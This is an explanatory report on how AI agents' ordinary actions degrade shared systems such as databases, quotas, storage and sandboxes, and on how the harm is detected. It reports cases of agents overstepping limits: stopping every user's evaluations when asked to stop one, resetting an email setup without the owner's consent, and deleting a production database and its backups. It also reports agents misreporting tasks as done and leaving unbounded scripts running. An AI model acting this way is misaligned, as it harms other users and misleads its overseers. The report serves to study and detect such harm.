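# Detecting the harm AI agents do to shared infrastructure and neighboring systems

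## Agents, shared systems and who can see the damage

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions toward a task and uses tools to carry them out. It might look up a customer, query a database, edit a program and run its tests. Much of this work happens in systems that other people and programs are using at the same time, so an agent can finish its task and report success but leave those systems slower, fuller, wrongly changed or out of service for everyone else. External harm is degradation that an agent causes in systems or work outside its own task. It can happen without an attack, and without any action that looks like a mistake in the agent's own records.

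Most of the tools for detecting external harm come from ordinary operations engineering, such as response times, connection counts and logs of who requested what. However, the evidence is usually split among the group that runs the agent, the group that runs the shared system and a third group that depends on that system. These groups may have no reason to talk until something goes badly wrong.

### What a deployed agent touches

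*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through the available tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. Because of the loop, nobody fixes the number of actions in advance. A conventional script for cleaning records runs the same queries every night, while an agent with the same job may try a query, get a poor result, write three others and hand parts of the work to copies of itself. Each running copy, or instance, has its own context, but all of them come from one specification, so a flaw in it appears in every copy at once.

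Agents act on familiar systems. They call APIs (application programming interfaces, which let one program request data or work from another). They read and write databases and file systems, add jobs to queues where other programs' jobs are waiting, and run programs on compute clusters, which are groups of machines that many users share. They also affect other agents, either by messaging them or by changing a file that another agent will read.

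That last kind of contact is often unplanned, and when it is, probably nobody has set up a way to monitor it. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that as of mid-2026 few organizations were deliberately connecting agents to one another. But agents working for different people in the same organization could still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases, and commercial coding agents were already starting worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel.

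### Requests, pools and locks

A request is a message asking a system to do something, such as return a page or run a query, and the program that sends it is the client. A rate limit caps how many requests a client or account may make in a given time. On the web, a server can refuse a client that exceeds the limit with the reply "429 Too Many Requests". *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defined this reply for HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most web APIs use. The reply may state how long to wait before trying again. In the paper's example, the server allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour and tells the client to wait 3,600 seconds.

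The standard lets each server decide how to identify a user and what to count, and it doesn't require a server to send a 429 at all. A server under heavy load may drop the connection instead. An agent operator (the person or organization that runs the agent and can stop it) therefore cannot take an absence of 429s as proof that the agent puts little load on the server. A limit that counts requests also treats a query that takes a millisecond the same as one that occupies the database for a minute.

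Opening a new database connection is slow, so services commonly reuse connections from a pool that is kept open. PgBouncer, a program that manages these pools for the PostgreSQL database, can assign a connection to a client for a whole session, for one query, or for one transaction (a group of commands that take effect together or not at all). When every connection is in use, the next client waits in line. By default, PgBouncer notifies a waiting client after 5 seconds and disconnects it after 120. A client that waits one second gets a slower answer without any notice or error.

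Clients can also queue for the data itself. A lock reserves a table or a row so that two transactions cannot make conflicting changes. According to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, a transaction normally keeps a lock until it ends, and any other transaction that needs a conflicting lock waits indefinitely. The exception is when two transactions block each other, in which case the database aborts one of them. A row lock stops other transactions from changing the row but not from reading it. The same documentation advises against keeping a transaction open while waiting for a user's input. An agent that keeps a transaction open while the model works out its next step delays waiting clients in much the same way.

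### How engineers describe a struggling system

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of its handbook on keeping large services running, recommends four basic measurements. Latency is the time a request takes. Traffic is the amount of demand, such as requests per second. Errors are requests that fail, including those that return the wrong content with a success code. Saturation is how close a resource is to full capacity, and many systems slow down well before they reach it.

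Average latency hides the slowest requests, which matter most here. Google notes that when a service has an average latency of 100 milliseconds, 1% of its requests can easily take 5 seconds each. The response time of the slowest requests is called tail latency, and it is usually measured by the 99th percentile, or p99, which is the time within which 99% of requests finish. Slow requests can affect more than 1% of users, because one page or one invoice may need many requests. If slow responses occur independently, a page that needs 20 requests has about an 18% chance of including at least one of the slowest 1% (1 − 0.99²⁰), and a page that needs 69 has about a 50% chance.

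Averaging over time also hides peaks in load. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, another chapter of the handbook, compares a system that serves a steady 100 requests per second with one that serves 200 in even-numbered seconds and none in between. Both have the same average load, but the second has twice the peak. An agent that alternates between waiting for its model and sending a batch of queries produces the second kind of load, and a chart that averages each minute into one point will hide the bursts.

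The chapter also defines the terms a team uses to say how good a service must be. A service-level indicator is a measured quantity, such as p99 latency or the share of requests that fail. A service-level objective is a target for that quantity. One of the chapter's examples requires 99% of a certain type of call to finish in under 100 milliseconds. Without an objective, people can notice that a service has become slower, but they have no agreed point at which somebody must deal with it.

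Engineers need records as well as measurements to find the cause of a problem. A log is a time-stamped list of events, usually from one program. A trace records the linked steps that one request or agent run took through several systems, so in principle an engineer can start from a slow query and work back to the agent run that sent it.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to clean its customer records by merging duplicates, correcting addresses and filling in missing fields. The agent reaches the customer database through a pool of 100 connections, which it shares with a billing service and several smaller services. One day, faced with a large backlog, the agent starts 15 workers that each hold 3 connections.

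| Client | Connections on a normal day | Connections wanted on the day of the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Billing service | 40 | 40 |
| Other services | 25 | 25 |
| Record-cleaning agent | 10 | 45 |
| Total | 75 | 110 |
| Pool limit | 100 | 100 |

On a normal day, a quarter of the connection pool is free and requests get a connection at once. When demand reaches 110 connections, up to ten requests at a time, including some from billing, have to wait for another client to return one. Billing's p99 latency rises from 200 to 1,400 milliseconds, even though it needs the same 40 connections as always. Meanwhile, the agent reports 99% task success.

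The agent's figure is accurate. Its own queries wait in the same queue, but a record that takes a second longer to clean still ends up clean. The agent also didn't bypass any barrier to do this. PgBouncer, for example, can cap the number of connections per user, but doesn't by default.

If the record-cleaning agent had merged the wrong customers or crashed halfway through the backlog, its success rate would have dropped (assuming somebody checks the results), and its operator would have had a reason to look and a place to start. The agent's score does not include the extra 1,200 milliseconds on billing's slowest requests. Task success and external harm are separate quantities. An agent that fails at its task may disturb nobody, or it may do as much damage as this one by trying the same failing query over and over.

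Even billing's own dashboard could hide the change if it showed only averages. Suppose 2% of billing's requests each wait an extra 1,200 milliseconds and the rest wait no extra time. The average rises by 24 milliseconds, which looks like normal variation, but the p99 now falls among the delayed requests.

### Three viewpoints

Three parties have a view of this event: the agent operator, the host and a neighbor. The host is whoever runs the shared system that the agent uses, which here is the company's database team. A neighbor is any other user, service or agent that depends on the same system, such as the billing service. One organization can fill more than one of these roles. In this example, all three parties work for the same company, which makes matters easier than they often are.

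The agent operator normally has the most detail about the agent, including its task, model output, tool calls and their results, cost and success rate, but the least about everything else. Even the record of the agent tends to have gaps. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that current tools often fail to record retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents, or represent them poorly. They describe a log that shows an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can later reconstruct what the call did. In the running example, a record of 15 workers starting would be valuable evidence, but it is the sort of handoff that such logs leave out. Even a complete log of the agent's activity would contain nothing about billing.

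PgBouncer, which manages a shared pool of database connections, shows administrators how many clients are waiting for a connection, how long the oldest of them has waited, and each client's user name, network address and current wait. It also lists an application name if the client set one. It counts time spent waiting for a connection separately from time spent running queries, which matters here because the database itself may be as fast as ever. A waiting client has no connection to the database yet, so the database's own list of active sessions does not include it. Google makes the general point with the example of a slow website, where engineers need the database's response times measured at both the web server and the database, or they cannot tell a slow database from a problem between the two.

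The host cannot tell from a user name and an address which task an agent was working on, or whether a one-second wait is trivial to the client or is holding up a customer's payment. Hosts on the open web may not know that a client is an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that only 7 publish stable identifying strings and address ranges that websites could use to verify them, and that 21 have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. One of the 30, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically so that a website can confirm where they came from. A company's own database team is better placed to identify an agent because it issues the accounts, but it loses that advantage if the agent shares an account with other programs.

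The neighbor feels the harm directly but has little information to explain it. The billing team can measure its own response times and errors, which are the best evidence that anyone has been hurt because, as Google warns, measurements taken only at the server can miss problems that users experience. The team can see much less of the shared system. PostgreSQL's *The Statistics Collector* explains that ordinary users get full details only of their own sessions. They can see that other sessions exist, along with their user names and databases, but many of the remaining columns are blank. PgBouncer likewise opens its administrative console only to users whom the host has listed, with narrow exceptions. A billing engineer who finds invoices running slowly will therefore reasonably suspect billing's latest software release first.

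### What detection has to answer

Nian and colleagues pose three questions about an agent that has done damage: what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. In their scenario, an agent emails information it should not have disclosed, and the recipient reports it the next day. Nobody may report a slowdown in billing, so before asking these questions, detection has to establish whether anything is degraded at all. In the running example, only billing's p99 and the host's count of waiting clients clearly show that something is.

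The size of the change comes next. Measuring it requires a baseline, the normal value against which to judge the agent's effect. Billing's p99 latency is seven times its usual 200 milliseconds, but 200 milliseconds would be the wrong baseline if the backlog fell on the last day of the month, when billing is always slow.

Attribution means establishing which agent, run and action caused an observed degradation, and a snapshot of the pool isn't enough to do this. In a snapshot, the agent has 45 connections and billing has 40, so they look like similarly heavy users. The history points to the agent, because its connections rose from 10 to 45 while billing's stayed at 40. The agent operator's records are then needed to show which run started the workers and why.

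Both the agent operator and the billing team need to be told about the damage. The operator can stop the extra workers, but all it has seen is a 99% success rate. The billing team needs to know at least so that its engineers stop looking for a nonexistent fault in their own code.

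## How an agent's ordinary actions damage shared systems

An agent working normally can deprive its neighbors of other resources besides database connections. Much of the damage in this section came from routine engineering commands, such as searching for a file or stopping a job. The cases differ in what runs out or breaks, who is affected, and how soon.

### Using up a shared quota

When several programs use the same account with an online service, they usually share its rate limit.

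Suppose the company in the running example pays an outside service to check postal addresses, and its account allows 600 requests a minute. Billing sends 200 a minute. On the day of the backlog, the agent's 15 workers send 40 a minute each, which would reach the limit on their own. Total demand is 800, so the provider refuses 200 requests a minute. If the refusals fall evenly, billing loses a quarter of its requests, or 50 a minute, though it sent no more than usual. The agent loses 150 a minute but can try them again later. Those retries add load, which can turn a shortage into an outage.

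The first symptom is a run of 429 replies to billing's requests. The provider sees a customer at its limit, which is normal, and the agent operator sees at most a slower run. Problems with daily quotas are harder to diagnose. If an agent uses up the day's allowance by 11 in the morning, it may have finished before billing sends its first request at noon, so an engineer who then looks for a busy client won't find one.

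Some shared resources have no stated quota. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated environments where an agent can run commands and change files. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that supplies them. One unit of DSec has about 160 machines and serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, and a single job can request up to 32,000 at once. In one experiment, the team started 8,192 containers (a lightweight kind of sandbox) across ten machines. When each container had to wait for all its task's files to download, the batch took over 60 minutes and wrote more than 1,600 GB to disk on each machine. When containers fetched only the parts they used, the batch took about 35 minutes and wrote about 700 GB per machine.

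It is normal to download everything a container needs before starting it. But everyone on the platform shares the disks and the network, and Huang and colleagues warn that the extra traffic interferes with sandboxes that are already running. A large batch of agents can therefore slow other sandboxes before any agent in the batch starts its task.

### Holding locks and connections

An agent can also delay its neighbors while doing almost nothing, if it keeps a transaction open while its model chooses the next step.

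Suppose an agent locks a customer's row and then runs eight commands in the same transaction. Each command takes a tenth of a second, and the model takes 20 seconds after each one to choose what to do next. The database does 0.8 seconds of work but keeps the row locked for about 160 seconds. A billing process that needs to change the row has to wait until the lock is released.

The database's processor is nearly idle throughout, so a chart of its workload looks healthy. The host could find the problem by listing which sessions are waiting for which locks, but needs a reason to look. Billing will probably notice first, when a payment hangs and then times out, but a locked row looks much like a slow database to billing.

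Huang and colleagues describe a similar mismatch between work and memory use in DSec. Sandboxes use little processor time while their agents wait for the model, so DeepSeek can put up to 800 small virtual machines or 3,200 containers on one machine. But an agent's earlier commands may have installed packages, opened files and started services, and much of that stays in memory between commands, where it can take up space another agent needs. DeepSeek has to actively share and reclaim memory to fit so many sandboxes on a machine.

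### Filling storage

The Unix command `yes` prints the letter y repeatedly until something stops it. People use it to answer repeated confirmation prompts. One agent on DSec ran it with nothing to stop it. The platform records command output so that users can collect it later, and it recorded tens of gigabytes from this command.

The data came from the platform's own record-keeping, not from a large file the agent saved. A limit on the size of the agent's files might therefore not have helped, depending on whether the platform counts those records toward the agent's allowance.

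The host gets more warning when storage is running out than it does with most other resources. If an agent writes 20 GB an hour to a disk with 500 GB free, the host has 25 hours to notice that free space is falling. Neighbors may get no warning. They work normally until the disk is full, and then the next program that tries to save something fails. Its error message reports a full disk but doesn't identify what filled it.

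Agents can also gradually use up storage by keeping records that nobody asked them to limit. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested this in a two-week study in February 2026. They set up six agents, each on a virtual machine with 20 GB of storage, and connected them to email and the chat service Discord. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model tools, lasting memory and access to messaging. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. All could run any command on their machines, some with administrator rights. Twenty AI researchers then interacted with the agents, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes trying to break them. Each agent had an owner who controlled its permissions, but other people ran many of the tests.

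In the storage test, a researcher who didn't own the agents asked two of them to remember all of their conversations. Each agent started a file and added to it after every exchange, without telling the owner. The researcher then sent emails with attachments of about 10 MB, and the email server stopped serving its users after the tenth.

This is weaker evidence about agents than it first appears. Ten such attachments come to about 100 MB, or half a percent of an agent's disk, so the mail system probably reached its own, much smaller limit. A person, not an agent, sent the attachments. The agents accepted a request with no upper bound and didn't tell the owner, which could cause real trouble over months but didn't obviously cause this outage.

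### Crashing a shared host

Another agent on DSec searched every file on the system for some text. On Linux, those files include special ones that expose the state of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory and hardware for every program. Reading one of these special files triggered a bug that crashed the kernel.

Searching from the top directory is careless, but people do it too, and reading a file shouldn't crash a machine. The agent had no way to know about the bug. Huang and colleagues classify this among failures caused by ordinary commands and mistakes, not deliberate attempts to do damage. They also report that an agent in a security exercise crashed the kernel by running commands inside its own container instead of on a separate practice machine. In another incident, an agent corrupted a file system's metadata (its records of which data belong to which file),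 and the file system shut down.

The number of neighbors a crash affects depends on how many share the kernel. Each of DSec's small virtual machines has its own kernel, but containers share their host machine's kernel, so one crash on a machine with 3,200 containers could interrupt thousands of unrelated tasks. Huang and colleagues don't report how many tasks these crashes interrupted.

The host and the neighbors notice a crash at once. A crash usually makes the agent's own run fail too, so it is one of the few kinds of external harm likely to lower the agent's success rate. The cause may still be hard to find, because machines stop responding for many reasons and a log stored on the crashed machine may be missing the agent's last command. An automatic restart could make things worse, because the agent might run the same search on a second machine.

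DeepSeek restricts which files and network addresses its agents can reach, but Huang and colleagues warn that these restrictions are no general defense against destructive behavior such as triggering kernel bugs. Separating users limits how far a fault can spread, but each machine then holds fewer sandboxes, even when nothing crashes.

### Applying a command too broadly

An agent can run the right command on too many targets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that when someone asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation, it ended all users' similar evaluations.

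The agent stopped the chosen evaluation as requested, so a check for only that result would have passed. But the agent also harmed other users by stopping their work, which none of them had asked it to do.

The host can also treat such an action as normal. If an agent has permission to cancel jobs, each of thirty cancellations is a valid command and produces no error. The other users will probably notice first, but only when they next check their jobs. For an overnight run, that could be the following morning, and they might assume the job had crashed.

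Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it released an early version of the model to its staff on February 24, 2026. The company wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't cause damage when it interacted with internal infrastructure. The model passed, though tests before deployment can miss this kind of behavior.

*Agents of Chaos* describes a smaller case in which the agent did ask before acting. A researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting an email. After looking for alternatives, it proposed resetting its entire local email setup, asked the researcher to confirm, and went ahead once they did. The researcher lost nothing by the reset, but Ash's owner, who had not agreed to it, had to reinstall the email software by hand.

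Ash then reported that the secret was gone. The reset had done far more than the researcher needed, but it affected only the agent's own machine, so the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. Asking for confirmation is a weak safeguard if the person who answers does not bear the damage.

### Writing plausible but wrong data

An agent can introduce errors into a shared system's data without slowing the system down or taking it offline. Suppose the record-cleaning agent finds two customers named Maria Lopez at the same address and merges their records, but they are mother and daughter. The merged record has a valid name and address and a long payment history. The database accepts it, and it passes a check for missing or badly formatted fields. Billing then sends one invoice instead of two.

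When an agent wrongly merges two customers' records, latency, traffic, error rates and saturation all stay normal. One of the customers may be the first to notice, perhaps a month later, when a payment appears on the wrong account. An agent that merges 4,000 pairs of records a day and gets 99.5% of them right makes 600 such mistakes in 30 days.

Delay also makes the damage harder to repair. By then, billing, other services and the nightly backups may have copied the merged records. Restoring last month's database would bring back both customers but erase a month of legitimate changes. Somebody would have to find each bad merge using whatever record the agent kept of the originals.

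Shapira and colleagues describe several cases of a related problem, in which agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed it was not. One case is Ash's report that the secret had been deleted. Status reports are also data when other people or agents rely on them. The secret in that test was a fictional password, and anyone who believed that the email containing it no longer existed would have had less reason to change the password.

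### Leaving processes running

A request to monitor something often has no natural end, and an agent may not set a stopping point itself. Shapira and colleagues tried four times to draw agents into endless activity that wasted resources. They first asked an agent named Ash to watch for recently modified files until nothing was changing. Ash checked at increasing intervals for about three minutes, then stopped.

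In a slightly different request, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and watch that file for signs that it was out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no condition for stopping and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later. But it left both scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

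The other two attempts involved conversations between Ash and an agent called Flux. In one, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, and the exchange ended after about six minutes. In the other, a researcher told each agent to reply to the other with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents continued for about an hour and designed a coordination protocol during that time. They then shut down the scheduled jobs that had kept the exchange going.

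The one-hour figure is a correction. In the first version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues reported that the exchange had lasted at least nine days, overstating its length by a factor of more than 200, and had used about 60,000 tokens (the pieces of text that language models process). The experiment grew out of a false alarm. An owner saw the agents replying to each other, panicked and took Flux down, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. Even people who ran the agents and had access to their logs misjudged what was still running and for how long.

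The background scripts are probably a more serious problem than the conversations, because nobody reads their output. Suppose an agent leaves ten scripts running each day, and each one queries a shared database every ten seconds. After 30 days, 300 scripts are sending 30 queries a second, day and night. No single script stands out, and the agent operator's records list only completed tasks. The host may eventually notice that traffic no longer falls overnight, unless the growth has been slow enough for the new level to look normal.

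A time limit can help. DSec reclaims a sandbox when its time runs out, which ends whatever is running inside, whereas a scheduled job on a permanent server normally continues until somebody removes it.

Agents can repeat themselves to people as well as to machines. When Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept replying to messages it had already answered. They had to refine the instruction over several days and eventually restricted it to unread messages. Anyone who received the repeated replies could have recognized the problem immediately, even though the agent was responding to email as instructed.

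OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, objected that the researchers had given the agents root access (full administrative control of a machine) against OpenClaw's recommendations, according to Gadget Review's *AI Agents Crumble Under Guilt Trips, Northeastern Study Reveals*. OpenClaw's documentation assumes one trusted operator for each installation and doesn't support sharing an agent among people who distrust one another. The researchers replied that real users often bypass permission prompts to avoid constant interruptions. In the corrected version of their paper, they acknowledge that they didn't follow OpenClaw's security recommendations and call the resulting set-up a "homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system".

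The objection is strong against the tests in which strangers took control of an agent or obtained private data from it, but weaker against the endless scripts, which don't require a hostile stranger. A trusted owner could easily make the same monitoring request, and OpenClaw's documentation describes a default in which such an owner's agent can run commands without asking for approval. The study doesn't establish how often an agent in a recommended set-up would respond with an endless script.

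### The pathways side by side

The table assumes that each party watches mainly its own system, as in the running example.

| What the agent does | How this causes damage | First symptom | Who probably sees it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends many requests through a shared account | It uses up a limit that covers several programs | Refused requests, such as 429 replies | A neighbor on the same account |
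| Keeps a transaction or connection open | Others wait while the agent waits for its model | Slow or hanging requests | A neighbor |
| Produces output or files without limit | Free space falls until programs can no longer save data | A shrinking amount of free space, then failed writes | The host if it tracks free space, otherwise a neighbor |
| Triggers a fault in a kernel or file system | One failure stops many programs | Lost sessions or an unresponsive machine | The host and neighbors, at about the same time |
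| Gives a command too many targets | Its permissions let it stop or delete other people's work | Missing jobs, files or records | The people whose work is missing |
| Writes plausible but wrong data | The data pass routine checks and spread to other systems | A complaint or an inconsistent total | A neighbor or its customers, often much later |
| Leaves scripts or scheduled jobs running | Small loads accumulate after the tasks end | Activity that no longer falls when work stops | The host |

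The last column doesn't list the agent operator. The operator may learn of a crash as quickly as anyone, because its own run fails, but in the other cases the agent can usually finish its work. One action can also cause damage in several ways. For example, a forgotten script that logs every query it makes adds load to the database and fills the disk. The host may fix the full disk without finding the script.

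### A deletion that everyone noticed

In April 2026, a coding agent destroyed the main database of PocketOS, a company that provides software for managing rentals. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes the agent as the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the live database and all of its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours. (The entry's summary is itself labeled as AI-generated, so its finer details deserve some caution.)

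A slow rise in billing's p99 latency takes careful measurement to find, but this failure stopped the service and gave the company an obvious reason to investigate. The damage still reached PocketOS's customers, who lost reservations and customer records. They hadn't asked the agent to do anything and had no way to stop it.

Faster detection would probably have made little difference. A monitor that checked the database once a minute would most likely have raised its first alarm after the nine-second deletion ended. The outage lasted 12,000 times as long as the deletion, and the loss of the backups must have made recovery much harder. Limits on what the agent could delete, or a backup it could not access, would have helped more than a better alarm. The operator has hours or weeks to intervene with the endless scripts or the agent that is slowly filling a disk, if somebody notices.

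### How often this happens

None of these cases can be used to estimate how often agents damage shared systems, because that requires both the number of incidents and the number of runs in which one could have occurred. Huang and colleagues report about 3 million sandboxes a day for one unit of DSec, but don't report how many crashes or full disks occurred. At that volume, an accident that affects one sandbox in a million would happen about three times a day. A few striking incidents could therefore reflect a very low risk per run or a much higher one.

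Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that certain failures could happen, which takes only one example. They state that their goal was "not to statistically estimate failure rates". Twenty researchers looked for weaknesses in six agents and changed their approach when a test failed, so although one of four looping attempts produced endless scripts, a quarter of monitoring requests wouldn't necessarily do so. Anthropic describes the misaligned actions of Mythos Preview as rare, but that applies to one model under the company's own conditions of use, and other agents have different permissions and neighboring systems.

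Public reports also probably overrepresent crashes and deletions compared with slowdowns and bad data, because an incident usually becomes public only if somebody notices the damage, connects it to an agent and chooses to report it. A database deleted in nine seconds is easy to notice and, with a log of the agent's commands, fairly easy to explain. An extra 1,200 milliseconds on 2% of billing's requests may never come to the attention of anyone who knows that an agent was running. Collecting more of the same reports wouldn't correct the imbalance. Researchers would need to measure what happened to neighboring systems during a representative sample of agent runs, including those that appeared to go well.

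## How added load becomes an outage

In the running example, billing recovers by itself. The record-cleaning agent finishes its backlog, the queue for database connections empties, and billing's p99 latency returns to 200 milliseconds. Other overloads spread to systems the agent never used, or continue for hours after it stops.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, another chapter of its handbook, defines a cascading failure as one that grows over time because of positive feedback. In one example, a group of servers is handling 1,000 requests a second when another group fails and its traffic moves over. The surviving group now receives 1,200 requests a second, more than it can handle. Some of its servers crash or miss their deadlines, so it completes far fewer than 1,000 requests a second. If the software that distributes traffic then sends the excess to a third group, that group can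 fail too. Google warns that the failure may spread this way in only a couple of minutes.

A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) proposed the idea as a common explanation for outages that engineers had been calling retry storms, death spirals and persistent congestion. The trigger may be trivial, such as a brief network fault, but the way the service and its clients react to the overload keeps the service down. An outage can be both cascading and metastable.

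### How a two-second pause becomes permanent

Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second and receives 280. If a client gets no answer within one second, it abandons the request and sends it once more. The database works through its queue in order, including the abandoned requests. Now suppose it pauses for two seconds.

1. In the first second of the pause, 280 requests arrive and wait.
2. In the next second, 280 new requests arrive, along with 280 retries from clients that have given up. The queue now holds 840 requests.
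3. The database resumes at full speed. A request that arrives now has 2.8 seconds of work ahead of it, so its client gives up and retries before the answer comes.
4. Every second now brings 280 new requests and 280 retries. That is 560 against a capacity of 300, so the queue grows by 260 a second.

The pause is over, and the database works normally again and answers 300 requests a second, as fast as it ever has. But each client has stopped waiting by the time its answer arrives, so the database's goodput, the rate at which it completes useful work, is zero.

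Without retries, the same pause would leave 560 requests in the queue. The database can handle 20 more requests a second than it receives, so it would clear the queue in 28 seconds, and answers would arrive on time again after about 13 seconds. A half-second pause would do no lasting damage even with retries, because no client would wait long enough to give up.

The overload doesn't end when traffic returns to normal. If new requests fall from 280 a second to 200, retries double them to 400 and the queue keeps growing. New requests must fall below 150 a second before they and their retries fit within the database's capacity. Engineers can also empty the queue, for instance by restarting the database. Or the database could refuse excess requests immediately, which takes little work. It would then complete up to 300 useful requests a second, more than the 280 new ones, and the retries would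 taper off.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) produced this kind of failure on a real database in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. They ran MongoDB on three servers under a steady load of about 6,200 requests a second. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. The researchers then briefly took processing power away from the main server.

| Processing power removed | Duration | Requests per second | Result |
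|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the test that didn't recover, clients were soon making about 20,000 attempts a second, three times the normal load, while goodput fell by about 90% to 600 a second. The team ran each test for 500 seconds to rule out a late recovery. One more second of disturbance, or 2 percentage points less processing power, turned a brief slowdown into an outage. Investigators can therefore infer little about the size of a disturbance from the size of the outage it started. An agent run that did no visible harm the first time might take down the same database when it is repeated.

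Huang and colleagues also give a general rule for finding the load below which a service always recovers once the trigger ends. This limit is the service's normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which an overload can multiply its work, and divided again by any factor by which the overload reduces its capacity. For the invented database, the limit is 150 requests a second with one retry per request and 75 with three. Most operators knowingly run above this limit because staying below it would leave much of their equipment idle.

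Losing cached data can sustain an overload, just as retries can. Many services keep popular data in a cache, a fast temporary store, so that the database answers only the remaining requests. If the cache loses its contents, the database receives a flood of requests and answers too slowly. The application then stops waiting before it has anything to put back in the cache, so the flood continues. Huang and colleagues reproduced this by deleting the most popular items from a cache. They counted a test as metastable if the service hadn't recovered within an hour.

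The same team searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, though a few of the reports had too little detail to be sure. They added one failure from Twitter, where some team members worked. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and the outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours. Public reports of outages, like those of agent incidents, probably overrepresent severe cases.

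### How one request becomes 64

Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. Google gives the example of a browser, a frontend server and a backend server that each make up to four attempts. Each attempt by one layer can trigger four by the next, so one click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the database.

All 64 attempts occur only if every attempt fails, which is most likely when the database is already overloaded. A limit of three retries looks modest to each team that sets it, and each team may not know the limits the others have set.

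An agent can add a fourth layer of retries. If it calls a failing tool three times before changing its approach, the 64 requests become 192. If the 15 workers in the running example each do this once, they send up to 2,880 requests to the database, but their own records would contain at most 45 failed calls.

Google recommends retrying at as few layers as possible and limiting the total number of retries, for example to 60 a minute for each running program. With a limit for each program, the total number of allowed retries still grows as workers are added. Fifteen workers that run as separate programs could together make 900 retries a minute within their limits.

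### What agents add

Ordinary software produced all of the failures above. Agents add several habits that make an overload more likely or harder to end.

AI agents often make many calls in parallel. Workers that start together tend to hit an error at about the same time, and if each waits exactly 30 seconds before trying again, they all retry at the same moment. Google advises clients to wait longer after each failure and to add a random delay. A team may have built this into its API client but not into the harness that decides when to restart a failed worker.

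Agents can also keep sending requests for longer than people do. A person who finds a website slow may refresh the page a few times but eventually stops, while an agent can keep going all night. However, the time the model spends thinking limits how often it makes calls. An agent that takes 20 seconds to choose each step makes only three calls a minute, far fewer than a simple script could. A single agent is therefore unlikely to cause an overload unless one of its calls uses a lot of the server's resources or the software underneath it turns each call into many.

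An agent can also get around a retry limit, because the limit normally counts attempts at one request. If a query times out, the agent may rewrite it, split it into parts or look for another route to the same data, and each variation counts as a new request with its own retries. The first query might still be running on the database when the agent sends its replacement. Trying variations is useful when the first query was wrong, but it adds load when the database was too busy to answer.

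Finally, several agents may respond to the same signal. Suppose server A is at 90% of capacity, an equally large server B is at 50%, and five agents can move traffic between them. Each agent moves 15% of a server's capacity from A to B, which alone would leave A at 75% and B at 65%. If all five act before any of them sees the result, A falls to 15% and B receives 125% of what it can handle. They might then all move the traffic back.

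Joe Vaccaro, an executive at Cisco, describes a similar conflict in SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026). In his hypothetical case, three agents notice a slow database. One doubles its capacity, another consolidates the servers to reduce waste, and a third sends more traffic to it. The database is down two minutes later. Vaccaro supports the scenario with three real outages from 2025, including one at Amazon Web Services in which two automated systems updated the same network settings in a conflicting order. In his account, none of the three involved AI agents, so they are evidence that correct automated actions can combine to cause an outage, but not that agents already do this often.

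### A repair agent restarts a service

Some companies use agents to repair their infrastructure. These agents are most active when something is already wrong, which is also when an extra disturbance is most dangerous.

Sayali Patil, an engineer who has worked at Cisco and Splunk, describes one such failure in a guest article for VentureBeat. An agent notices that a service is responding slowly and restarts it, which is reasonable and something people do too. But three other services are handling their peak traffic, a shared pool of database connections is 87% full, and the database is rebuilding an index in the background. After the restart, waiting clients all send their requests to the recovering service at once, and the overload spreads to the systems around it.

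If the pool has 100 connections, 13 are free. A service that normally opens its connections gradually may ask for far more than 13 when all its copies start together. It may also return with an empty cache and send the database requests that the cache would normally have answered. The index rebuild leaves the database less able to handle them. If the agent then checks the service again, finds it even slower and restarts it a second time, the agent itself keeps the overload going. (Patil doesn't describe a second restart, but nothing in the scenario would prevent one.)

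Patil reports having watched this failure happen but gives no organization, date or measurements. The mechanism this practitioner describes is believable because each step is a known way for services to fail.

Huang and colleagues found that engineers often ended metastable failures by restarting servers, because a restart clears the queue, so a ban on restarts would be a poor response. The agent in Patil's account lacked information about the connection pool, the database and the other services' traffic. Patil proposes that agents check signals like these before acting, and wait or ask a person when too little capacity remains.

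### GitHub's growth and its outages in 2026

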